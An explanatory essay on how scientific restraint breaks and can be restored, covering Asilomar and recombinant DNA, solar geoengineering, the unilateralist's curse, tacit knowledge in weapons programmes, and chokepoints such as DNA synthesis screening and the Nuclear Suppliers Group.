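# Restoring scientific restraint after a taboo has broken

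## Scientific restraint and how it breaks

Scientific restraint is a limit, informal or legal, on discussing, publishing, funding, testing or using something that people judge dangerous. Governments set some of these limits by law or treaty, and scientists set others by promising one another to hold back. There were examples of both in early 1975. In February, a group of biologists met at Asilomar, California, to agree on rules for a new kind of genetic experiment, and in March the Biological Weapons Convention came into effect. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares the meeting, which it describes as the work of individual scientists, with the convention, which it describes as the work of states.

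A taboo is looser than a treaty or a promise. It is an unwritten restraint that only disapproval keeps in place, so nobody can formally repeal it, and people may disagree for years about when it ended or whether it ever existed.

When scientific restraint fails, some people try to restore it. Their chances of success depend a good deal on which of five things they want to limit.

| Object of the limit | What people hold back from | Example |
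|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Raising the idea in public as a serious option | Climate scientists' avoidance of solar geoengineering (cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight) before 2006 |
| Publication | Printing results or instructions | The 1979 court order against a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb |
| Funding | Paying for the work | The US government's 2014 suspension of money for certain virus experiments |
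| Experiment | Doing the work, in a laboratory or outdoors | The 1974 pause on some experiments with recombined DNA |
| Use | Putting the result to work in the world | Laws against starting a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo |

Science can lose one of these five limits and keep others. Gene editing that children would inherit is not taboo to discuss, but legal limits on its use remain. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) wrote openly about altering human eggs and sperm and called for vigorous public debate, but also reported that many scientists thought nobody should attempt it without clear medical benefit and complete assurance of safety. Thirty years later, discussion had, if anything, increased. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, the biologist and historian Matthew Cobb (2025) describes a series of huge global summits on the subject and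 notes that the practice is illegal in most countries.

### Recombinant DNA: a limit agreed early

Scientists can even arrive at a limit on experiments through open discussion. The standard example is recombinant DNA, which is DNA that researchers have joined from different organisms. The fullest account used here is *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the later disputes over this research. According to Fredrickson, the biochemist Paul Berg planned in 1971 to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, telephoned to object. Berg asked around, found others who were worried, and postponed the *E. coli* step.

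Two years later Herbert Boyer told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen had spliced together two plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA), each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. The audience voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a study committee. Berg chaired the committee, which in July 1974 asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The pause was to last until scientists understood the hazards better or had adequate methods for stopping the molecules from spreading.

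About 150 molecular biologists, some 90 of them American and the rest from 12 other countries, met at Asilomar in February 1975 with 16 journalists watching. On the last morning they voted overwhelmingly for the wording "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Only four or five people opposed the full statement, including James Watson, who had helped to launch the moratorium and now wanted it ended without categorical restrictions.

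The final text, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), replaced the pause with four levels of containment. Experimenters were to estimate the risk of their work and choose the level to match. The lowest level required laboratory coats and banned eating at the bench, while the highest required air locks, showers and filtered or incinerated exhaust air. From the moderate level upwards, experimenters also had to use weakened bacteria and carrier DNA that could barely multiply outside the laboratory. Experiments stayed off limits if they involved DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, toxin genes, or batches of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

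The day after the conference closed, an NIH advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Fredrickson dates the first substantive loosening of restrictions to the end of 1978. By 1995, according to Berg and Singer, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and good high schools taught them.

Berg and Singer write that the moratorium was "universally observed", though they were judging their own work. They also concede that the scientists who had insisted the research posed no risk turned out to be right, after millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. Fredrickson thinks the conference should be judged by what its participants could know in 1975, not by hindsight. That seems fair to the participants, but it doesn't answer the complaint that restraint can have drawbacks without preventing any harm,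 which comes back in every later dispute.

Several things made this limit unusually easy to agree on. Most of the people who could do the experiments fitted into one chapel. The NIH paid for much of the work in the United States and some of it in Europe. The pause was short and covered a narrow set of experiments, and weakened bacteria offered a way to resume. Fear of liability and regulation also helped. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained negligence, strict liability and the powers of workplace regulators to the scientists. In Cobb's reading, the participants accepted their own rules because they expected federal ones to be harsher.

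Even so, researchers got around the earliest restraint through displacement, the continuation of restricted work in another country or with another funder, company or method. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, argues that Berg's suspension of the tumour virus experiments gave Boyer and Cohen their opening, since they could explore the same techniques with non-viral material. John Morrow, a Stanford graduate student who had seen a colleague abandon her part of the SV40 project, joined them and cloned frog DNA in bacteria, which was much less likely to alarm anyone. Berg learned of it only afterwards and was upset because his group had lost its claim to be first.

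Commercial interests were also involved. Cohen filed an invention disclosure with Stanford in June 1974, a month before the call for a moratorium, which he and Boyer both signed. Berg found out about the resulting patent application a few weeks before Asilomar and was horrified. Cobb argues that if the news had come out then, self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quick. A promise among scientists who publish their work also could not restrain secret weapons programmes. The Soviet Union had recently begun one to develop biological weapons, and members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

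### Four ways of breaking

The restraint on solar geoengineering broke, or seemed to break, with an essay by Paul Crutzen, who had shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry for work on the ozone layer. *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (Crutzen, 2006) noted that sulphate particles from burning fossil fuels contribute to more than 500,000 premature deaths a year but also reflect sunlight, so cleaning them up would warm the planet. Crutzen suggested exploring a substitute, in which balloons or artillery would carry sulphur into the stratosphere. Particles last one to two years there, compared with about a week lower down, and much less sulphur would therefore produce the same cooling.

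Crutzen based his estimate of how much sulphur would be needed on the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. Six months after the eruption, about 6 million tonnes of its sulphur remained in the stratosphere, and climate scientists had calculated that this produced a cooling effect of 4.5 watts per square metre. If cooling is proportional to the amount of sulphur, each million tonnes provides 0.75 watts. Replacing the 1.4 watts of cooling lost to cleaner air would then take about 1.9 million tonnes in the stratosphere, and offsetting the 4 watts of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide would take about 5.3 million. Crutzen estimated that the smaller scheme would cost $25 billion to $50 billion a year.

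He asked for less than a reader might expect from the numbers. He wrote that research on the subject "should not be tabooed", and that it should start with computer models and move to small atmospheric tests only if the modelling results justified them. He called emission cuts by far the better answer and opposed deployment unless it had proven net advantages. In effect, he rejected the limit on discussion outright, wanted the limit on experiments relaxed in steps, and kept the limit on use.

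Twenty years after Crutzen's essay, the information service SRM360 asked specialists how much difference it had made. In SRM360's *Different Takes*, the climate modeller Govindasamy Bala recalls that even talking about geoengineering was taboo, and says publications "went through the roof" after the essay. The political scientist Ina Möller is sceptical that the essay had so much effect. She points out that advisers to the US president had raised the idea of reflecting more sunlight in 1965, that the National Academy of Sciences gave geoengineering a whole section of a 1992 report, and that research and defence bodies were already holding workshops on it in 2003 and 2004. She sees Crutzen as the ideal figurehead for a revival that was already under way.

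The two accounts can both be true. Official advisers could mention the idea in reports while most climate scientists avoided it, and a Nobel laureate's signature then made it more respectable among the scientists. The limits on publication and funding loosened afterwards. Lawrence and Crutzen (2017), in *Was breaking the taboo on research on climate engineering via albedo modification*, describe several large national and international projects and a run of assessment reports within a decade. But Harvard cancelled SCoPEx, the best-known planned outdoor balloon test, before it released any particles, and nobody has used the method on a scale that would cool the climate.

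In the other main cases, restraint broke at a different point. Secrecy law restricted publication of hydrogen bomb designs until 1979, when the US magazine *The Progressive* prepared to print an account that the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together from open sources and interviews. The government went to court to block publication.

In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. The public argument over whether anyone should do such work followed the experiments.

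Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, had only a weak habit of caution to begin with. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse. After its chatbot ChatGPT succeeded in late 2022, rivals competed openly, and a company that held back risked falling behind.

### Why putting a limit back is a different task

The scientists at Asilomar were deciding about work that most of them had not yet started, whereas anyone who wants to restore a limit faces people who are already doing the work. When Ben Kravitz, another of SRM360's contributors, began working on geoengineering in 2007, he read every paper ever published on it in a couple of days. In October 2026 more than 250 people from six continents attended a three-day summit in Reykjavik on deliberate intervention in the climate, as Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s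 Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports. They were deeply divided over money, governance and deployment, but many now have careers, grants or organisations that a new limit would threaten, which nobody had to consider in 2006.

Competition also makes restraint harder to maintain. Berg's group lost a scientific first because he postponed his work, and its competitors were colleagues in neighbouring laboratories who shared materials. Competing companies or governments could lose much more by waiting, and each has reason to suspect that the others will carry on. Publication adds a further difficulty, because although a journal can decline to print a method, readers will still know it if it has already been published.

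The tools that worked in 1975 also work less well now. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) locates Asilomar's legacy more in its approach to scientific self-regulation than in its particular rules. Self-regulation works best when the people who promise restraint are the same people who could break that promise. Once investors, ministries and foreign laboratories are involved, scientists can promise only for themselves. Berg came to doubt that such a conference could happen again, according to InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*.

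Cobb goes further, arguing that a technology should be debated before it becomes a commercial reality and that once large financial interests arrive, as with AI, it is already too late to do much. He also insists in the same essay that no technology is inevitable and that calling for a ban can be perfectly sensible. The history above supports a weaker claim, that delay makes restraint harder. Whether it is too late needs checking case by case, because it may still be possible to limit a technology's use long after it has become impossible to limit discussion of it.

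### What would count as success

Three questions give a workable test. Did the targeted act stop? Did it move elsewhere? Did the limit last?

Whether research has stopped depends on which act is meant. A campaign against outdoor geoengineering tests may succeed while the number of papers on the subject rises every year, so counting papers would make it look like a failure. The opposite mistake is to count a project as stopped when one laboratory has closed it but it has reopened under another funder. A moratorium is supposed to end, so it should be judged against its own stated condition. A permanent ban that lapsed after seven months would have failed, but the recombinant DNA pause was intended to give way to rules, and it did so after about seven months.

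The 1974 moratorium did well by these standards. The deferred experiments stopped, as far as Berg and Singer knew, and the graded rules held for years before regulators relaxed them based on better evidence. The displacement that Yi describes followed Berg's earlier, private pause.

None of this settles whether a limit was wise. If the biologists had banned recombinant DNA for good and everyone had obeyed, the ban would have passed all three tests, but people with diabetes would have gone without the insulin that engineered microbes now make. People who think restraint is harmful can agree that a limit held and still object to it.

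The questions suggest an order of work for anyone who wants to restore a limit. The first step is to settle which of the five objects can still be restrained, given what is already public and how many people can act on it. The second is to find a chokepoint, meaning a scarce input, place, payer or gatekeeper that the activity must pass through and that someone can control. The third is to choose an instrument, such as a court order, a funding suspension, a criminal law, a treaty or a bargain between competitors. The last is to judge the result, after enough time has passed for the work to have reappeared elsewhere. Campaigners who start with the instrument can easily spend years on a treaty or ban aimed at something that nobody can stop any longer.

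## Testing the claim that the genie is out of the bottle

Anyone who proposes to restore a limit is likely to hear that the genie is out of the bottle. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. People cannot unlearn what they already know.
2. What they know is enough to act on.
3. Among all those able to act, someone will.
4. So a limit holds back only careful people and leaves the field to careless ones.

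The conclusion needs all three premises. Each can be true of one technology and false of another, so they need separate tests.

### Can people unlearn it?

Published facts are close to permanent. Nobody can remove Crutzen's sulphur calculations from twenty years of journals and hard drives. The knowledge that something works is even harder to withdraw, and it is valuable even without the details, because later teams then know that their effort will not be wasted.

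Skill is less durable than written knowledge. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi on the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store and copy it without meeting anyone. Tacit knowledge is know-how that nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could. People learn it through practice, usually alongside someone who already has it, and it can disappear when the people who have it retire.

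In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from this that if states stopped designing nuclear weapons and trained no new designers, the world would in an important though qualified sense have uninvented them. A state that wanted the weapons back would face something more like reinvention than copying. The uninvention would be incomplete because the reinventors would still have the published physics, much better computers and the certainty that a bomb can work.

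*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) applies the idea to disarmament policy. It treats a nuclear weapons complex as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, and includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

Forgetting, though, is a very slow way to restore restraint. A generation of specialists has to leave without successors, so the work must already have stopped. For a campaigner trying to stop it, the premise that knowledge can't be unlearned is close enough to true.

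### Is the knowledge enough to act on?

The better evidence from the tacit knowledge studies shows how much instructions leave out. In a summary of their research for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that Manhattan Project physicists expected producing plutonium or enriched uranium to be hard and turning it into a bomb to be simple. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

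Later weapons programmes provide a harder test, because they began knowing that the bomb worked. The Soviet Union also had design information from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Los Alamos opened in 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union took four years from the summer of 1945 to test one, and Britain took more than five from its decision in early 1947. If explicit knowledge had been enough, both should have been quicker than Los Alamos.

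Both followers also had to build an industry to make the explosive material, in economies that the war had damaged, so a lack of tacit knowledge doesn't fully explain their delays. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists some of what a country needs besides the will: enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, a test site and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. A country can't get any of these from a document, and only some of them are skills.

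Biological weapons programmes have struggled, even though microbes multiply by themselves and no ingredient is as scarce as plutonium. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares the large Soviet and American efforts with those of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She concludes that money, materials and published methods matter less than people assume, and that success depended more on whether an organisation could keep experienced people together and let them learn from one another. Managers who separated their teams to keep a programme secret also kept them from solving each other's problems. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin killed nobody, and its deadly attacks used nerve gas.

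A handful of secretive and often badly run programmes cannot show what a well-run one could do. Missing know-how slowed the Soviet and American programmes, but both states were determined and had enough time to overcome this, and they eventually produced weapons.

The usual reply is that technology is shrinking the part of the work that people must learn by hand. Companies synthesise DNA to order, kits replace procedures that once took months to master, and robots can do repetitive bench work. An AI model can read a description of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, which used to be a supervisor's job. This reply is strong for biology but weaker for nuclear weapons, because people still need plutonium however well they are taught. It also means that evidence from the 1940s to the 1990s shows how hard the work was then, but offers little reassurance about how hard it is now.

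Software is the extreme case, because the premise that the knowledge is enough to act on is true for a released AI model. Training a frontier model from scratch takes a great deal of unpublished skill. But once a developer releases the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone with suitable computers can run a copy with very little skill.

### Will someone act?

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave the best-known argument that someone will go ahead. They imagine several people who want only the common good, each able to carry out an act that affects everyone. Each estimates whether the act would do more good than harm, and each estimate contains some error. If the act is harmful, most of them will see that and hold back, but it will still happen if just one person badly overestimates the benefits.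 The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate in the group rather than the average. This is the unilateralist's curse, named after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overvalued the goods.

The arithmetic is short. Let *p* be the chance that any one actor wrongly goes ahead, and *n* the number of actors. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance *P* that at least one acts is therefore

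*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose *p* is 0.02, so each actor has a 2% chance of making the mistake. With 5 actors, 0.98 to the fifth power is about 0.90, and *P* is about 10%. With 50 actors, 0.98 to the fiftieth power is about 0.36, and *P* is about 64%. *P* rises only because there are more actors, since each one is still just as likely to make the mistake.

An earlier version, *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), connects *p* to how harmful the act is. Each actor's estimate equals the true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, each actor has about a 16% chance of mistaking the act for a good one, and with four actors the odds that at least one does so are roughly even. At two standard deviations below zero, *p* falls to about 2%, as in the example above. Far fewer well-meaning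 people would mistake an obviously catastrophic act for a good one, so the curse is worst for acts that are moderately harmful and hard to judge.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose that actors in this position should make themselves less likely to act unilaterally. One method is to ask, "What if I am the only one who thinks this is a good idea?" and to require a larger expected benefit before acting. In their worked example, a sole actor should proceed on any estimate above zero. With two actors, the threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, to 1. Another method is to keep one's own opinion but leave the decision to the group, a law or a custom.

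The same paper points out that the curse also works in reverse. When a plan needs everyone's agreement, the most pessimistic member decides whether it goes ahead. This makes it harder to restore a limit by treaty. If 50 states must all ratify and each has an independent 2% chance of refusing, the treaty has a 64% chance of failing. An agreement that takes effect among willing states avoids this problem but leaves the others free to act.

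#### When actors are not independent

The 64% figure holds only if actors decide independently, but real actors read the same journals, consult the same experts and watch one another. Suppose that every actor relies on one climate model, with a 10% chance of a flaw that makes a harmful scheme look attractive. Each actor has a 20% chance of going ahead if the flaw is there and no chance otherwise. Each actor's overall chance of acting is still 2%, but the chance that at least one acts can't exceed 10%.

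| Number of actors | Chance that someone acts, independent errors | Chance that someone acts, shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 7% |
| 20 | 33% | 10% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |

When actors share a flaw, adding more of them soon makes little difference, and checking the model helps more than reducing the number of people who could act. If each of 50 actors has a 2% chance of acting and we assume nothing about independence, the chance that at least one acts could be anywhere from 2%, if they all decide alike, to 100%, if exactly one is bound to act and nobody knows which.

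Actors also respond to one another. A country may hold back if it expects punishment, which lowers *p*, or hurry if it expects a rival to move, which raises it. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), a paper on the financial effects of cooling the planet, raises the further possibility that a credible threat by one climate-vulnerable country to deploy alone may push others to deploy jointly first. The formula cannot describe this because it treats each decision as independent.

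The actors also aren't always trying to serve the common good. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a collection on the geopolitics of geoengineering, observes that states and companies increasingly seem to want a strategic edge from these technologies. An actor who gains privately from a harmful act may go ahead even without misjudging the harm, which makes the premise stronger than the model suggests.

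Another objection is that the word "curse" assumes the lone actor is usually wrong. The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites a concession by Bostrom and his co-authors that history does not clearly favour their principle. Many people who broke with a consensus benefited the world. The arithmetic applies equally to whistleblowers and reckless experimenters. It shows only that the more people are able to carry out a harmful act, the less likely restraint is to hold.

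#### Who could cool the planet?

Solar geoengineering is the favourite example of the curse. In the 2013 version, any of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the Earth, and nineteen decide against it while one goes ahead. If each nation independently had a 2% chance of going ahead, there would be a 33% chance that at least one would. Whether twenty is the right number is an empirical question, and people who have studied it disagree.

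Part of the disagreement is over who could afford geoengineering. ECGI's *Cooling the planet on credit*, which summarises the research behind *The Geoengineering Put*, puts the cost at perhaps $10 billion to $20 billion a year at scale, within reach of more than one country. AEI's *The promise of geoengineering* cites a similar estimate, $18 billion a year for each degree of warming avoided, from a paper that placed a programme of that size beyond the reach of individuals and small states.

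Harvard's climate institute, the Salata Institute, returned to the question in November 2026. Its *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to gain control of the Earth's temperature. Even without that control, a rogue player could still release some particles and cause a diplomatic crisis, with almost no effect on the temperature.

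The main obstacle may be getting the aircraft rather than the money. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, put the annual cost of a large programme in the tens of billions of dollars and accept that the richest companies and individuals might be able to pay it. In their scenario, 1°C of cooling by mid-century would take between just under a hundred and several hundred specialised high-altitude aircraft, which nobody makes today. The firms that could design them depend so heavily on their home governments as customers that they would be very unlikely to do so against those governments' wishes.

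On that basis, Horton and his co-authors count ten states with the technical capacity: the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India and Brazil. A state would also need airbases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres, though this is a smaller obstacle. They think only the United States and China are powerful enough to keep flying the aircraft against strong opposition from other countries, and that either could stop the other eight. They do not claim to know whether one of the two could stop the other.

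The risk depends heavily on the number of actors. If we keep the 2% for illustration, the chance that at least one acts is 33% with twenty independent actors, 18% with ten and 4% with two. Horton and his co-authors call their conclusions provisional, however, and they chose an extreme scenario that they do not consider sensible. A slower or regional programme would need fewer aircraft and might provoke less opposition, so more states could attempt it, though the number may still be small. Wake Smith, one of the three authors, said in Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024) that only the largest economies could afford the aircraft for a programme limited to the poles.

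Roderick Hyde's *A Planetary Cooling Hose* (2025) makes the most direct case against all this. It proposes replacing the aircraft with a 20-kilometre hose held up by balloons. A pump on the ground would push hydrogen sulphide up the hose at about 50 gallons a minute, and the gas would form reflective droplets in the stratosphere. Each hose would deliver 100,000 tonnes of sulphur a year, and Hyde calculates that about twenty could offset the warming from carbon dioxide. He thinks one group could design and build a prototype for tens of millions of dollars, then hand it to a second group to test. Others could copy it, which in his view would put geoengineering within reach of many governments and of hundreds of companies, organisations and rich individuals.

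Hyde accepts that almost none of them would try, but the size of the pool raises the odds. Two hundred independent actors with a one-in-a-thousand chance each produce the same 18% overall chance as ten states with a one-in-fifty chance each.

But nobody has built the hose. Hyde says the greatest challenge is wind, which could make the hose collapse, and he calls his estimate of four to five years to completion a well-informed guess at best. The Manhattan Project physicists were also confident that the engineering would be easy. Although Hyde's design is weak evidence that the number of capable actors has already grown, it is a good reason to expect that it will.

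In *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, Reynolds and Wagner consider another route, without large hardware, in which non-state groups cool the planet with many small high-altitude balloons. This would be hard to police, but it is not really a case of the unilateralist's curse, because no single participant could change the climate. Organisers would have to recruit and keep many people.

Whoever starts cooling the planet must keep replacing the particles, because they are short-lived. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), which proposes technical tools for running such a programme jointly, says one powerful state could conceivably act alone but would be unlikely to sustain the programme politically for the decades required. A large aircraft programme would probably not stay secret, according to Physics World's *Could an anti-global-warming atmospheric spraying programme really work?*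 Opponents would therefore have years to object, bargain or retaliate.

The premise that someone will act is therefore strongest when a single act is enough and nobody can reverse it. Examples include publishing a secret, as *The Progressive* did with its hydrogen bomb article in 1979, and releasing a dangerous virus or an AI model's weights. The premise is much weaker when a visible organisation has to continue the work for decades.

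### What limits can still do

The genie argument is very hard to answer when a complete method is openly available and cheap to copy, and when those seeking restraint have no law or payment that could influence at least one capable rival. Then, much as critics of voluntary limits say, careful people stop, the work continues elsewhere, and those who stopped lose whatever influence they had over how others do it.

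Even so, the conclusion is too strong. Careful people often develop and publish the methods that careless people later copy, so their restraint may slow everyone. Some limits also bind careless people, for example when a supplier that everyone depends on stops selling. A limit may also delay an act that it fails to prevent.

Postponement has value even if someone eventually acts. If the 2% is each actor's chance of going ahead in any given year, then with fifty independent actors, someone will probably act within the first year. With five, it takes about seven years for the odds to reach even. Cutting the number from fifty to five would therefore mean a delay of about six years, though a critic could still call it a failure because, given long enough, someone acts in both cases.

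Those years of delay achieve little unless people use them to prepare. Biologists in 1974 and 1975 used a few months to work out containment rules. Health agencies could use a delay to develop vaccines, and AI developers could use one for safety research.

Delay also harms people when the restricted work is a remedy. Hyde expects supporters of geoengineering to argue that forbidding it means permitting global warming, which is a serious point for people already suffering from extreme heat. He still thinks the most effective response would be to control and regulate the technology, and to set up an international system before anyone builds a hose. So Hyde sees a reason to act early even though he believes cheap hardware makes adoption much more likely.

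The checklist below applies these tests to each of the five objects of restraint, with solar geoengineering in late 2026 as the worked case.

| Object | What to ask | A limit can still work if | Solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Do respected scientists and official bodies already debate it openly? | They mostly avoid it by choice | No: journals, governments and summits discuss it |
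| Publication | Is an essential step still secret? Could a reader use the text without scarce skills or materials? | The missing step is hard to rediscover, or few people hold it | No for the basic method, which has been public for decades |
| Funding | How many payers could support the work, and would another step in if one withdrew? | A few payers cover most of the cost and will act together | Partly: many could pay for a small test, few for a full programme |
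| Experiment | Can outsiders detect it? Does it need a permit, a site or unusual equipment? | Authorities can see it and have power over the place where it happens | Partly: a government can stop tests at home but not abroad |
| Use | Is one act enough, or must the user continue for years? Could opponents make the user stop? | Use is visible, continuous and dependent on others | Yes for now: large-scale cooling needs aircraft that nobody has built and decades of flights |

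## Choosing a chokepoint

A campaigner who knows which act to stop still has to decide where to apply pressure. Nobody can watch every laboratory, but people who do dangerous work need supplies, a place to work and funding. Where very few people or organizations provide one of these, there may be a chokepoint.

Five questions help to tell a real chokepoint from an input that only looks important.

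1. Is the input necessary? If some people can do the work without it, a control will miss them.
2. Do few parties supply it? Seven exporters can meet in one room, but seven hundred cannot.
3. Can anyone see its use? A supplier who can't tell a dangerous purchase from a harmless one must refuse everybody or nobody.
4. Does someone have authority over it? A regulator, owner or payer must be able to refuse and make the refusal stick.
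5. How easily can people replace it? An input may be essential today, but blocked buyers may find another seller or learn to make their own.

The answer to the last question often decides the outcome, and it changes over time. A ban on sales encourages blocked buyers to look for substitutes and suppliers outside the ban to offer them.

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes a search for a chokepoint against engineered pathogens. Its authors and their research partners spent several months assessing more than 200 candidates, from pipettes to safety cabinets. Every biologist needs pipettes, so buying one reveals nothing about the buyer's intentions. Hobbyists already make their own version of the standard broth for growing bacteria. Synthetic DNA was the best candidate because nearly every route to an engineered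 pathogen needs it, each order shows what the customer wants to make, and few companies can produce long, accurate pieces. The authors work for Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds DNA screening, so they had a stake in the answer, but readers can check each of their reasons separately.

Most disputes over restraint involve some of the following candidates.

| Chokepoint | Who holds it | Main attraction | How it usually fails |
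|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Ministries, foundations, investors | A payer can stop quickly, often without a new law | Another payer steps in |
| Sites and permits | Landowners, regulators, host communities | The work is visible and the authority is clear | The project moves somewhere more willing |
| Materials | Producers, exporters | Suppliers can check buyers before delivery | Buyers use a supplier outside the agreement or make their own |
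| Equipment | Manufacturers, governments that license exports | Complex machines, such as advanced AI chips, have few makers | Machines already sold keep working |
| Journals | Editors, publishers | Scientists want credit for their results | Authors publish elsewhere, and the experiment is already over |
| Professional standing | Universities, scientific societies, licensing bodies | Disapproval is cheap and can cross borders | People with private backing do without their colleagues' approval |

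Governments often start with funding because they can withdraw their own money without anyone else's consent, but this doesn't restrain research they don't fund. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that US federal policy generally does not cover privately funded biology, apart from rules on certain listed agents and toxins. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, about a quarter of the research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding.

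### How much a chokepoint can stop

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the tests combine. Suppose that 80% of attempts at some activity need the input, that suppliers or inspectors detect 90% of those, and that 70% of the people they detect find no substitute. The share of attempts stopped is

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.504

or about 50%. Out of 100 attempts, 20 never needed the input, 8 escape detection and about 22 go ahead with a substitute. Three respectable percentages therefore produce a control that misses half of what it is meant to stop.

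| Factor | Starting value | Share stopped if this factor rises by 10 points | Share stopped if this factor reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that need the input | 80% | 57% | 63% |
| Those attempts that someone detects | 90% | 56% | 56% |
| Detected people who find no substitute | 70% | 58% | 72% |

If each point of improvement takes the same effort, working on the weakest factor helps most. Here, perfect detection would add less than 6 percentage points, while closing off every substitute would add about 22. The first factor depends mostly on the technology, and a campaigner can change it only by picking a different input. In practice, the useful work is often the dull job of recruiting the remaining suppliers and countries. IFP complains that people drift towards the interesting technical problem of catching disguised DNA orders when many companies still don't check orders at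 all.

The calculation overstates the control's value in two ways. It treats all attempts alike, but the most determined people are the most likely to find substitutes, so stopping half the attempts may remove much less than half the danger. It also assumes that each person tries only once. If a person can make three attempts and faces the same odds each time, the chance of stopping all three is 0.504 cubed, or about 13%. A refusal is much more useful if the supplier also reports it to someone who can investigate.

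### Nuclear exports after India's test

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and described the test as peaceful. Canada had sold India the reactor that helped produce the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run on natural uranium. Henry Kissinger, then the US secretary of state, told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards were "lousy" too, according to records collected in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*.

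Kissinger's officials offered him either a large, well-publicised conference or a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters, and he chose the quiet meeting. The first US proposal asked for "special restraints" on exports of technology for enriching uranium and for reprocessing used fuel to extract plutonium. These are the two ways to make the explosive material for a bomb. The seven suppliers that first met in London in 1975 were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan (Reitmann, 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*).

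By the five tests, this was a very good chokepoint. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and few countries then sold the plants that make them. The plants are large and hard to hide, and governments already licensed the exports. Each exporter also had a commercial reason to want an agreement, because an exporter that held back alone would lose the sale to a competitor.

The group's guidelines, published in 1978, cover nuclear materials, reactors, and enrichment and reprocessing equipment. Since 1992 a buyer has had to open all its nuclear activities to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency, not just the plant it is buying. The rule is looser for a second list of "dual-use" goods, which are ordinary industrial products, such as machine tools and lasers, that can also help to make weapons. For these, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group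 (NSG) at a Glance*, inspectors need access only to the activity or facility that will use the goods.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not adopt its dual-use list until 1992, after more than a decade without meeting and the discovery of how close Iraq had come to a bomb. Pakistan had already shown how buyers could get around controls on complete plants. In 1978 France withdrew from a contract to build a reprocessing plant there, but by then Pakistan was also pursuing enrichment, using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands and parts bought from European companies. Khan's network later became a supplier itself, selling enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

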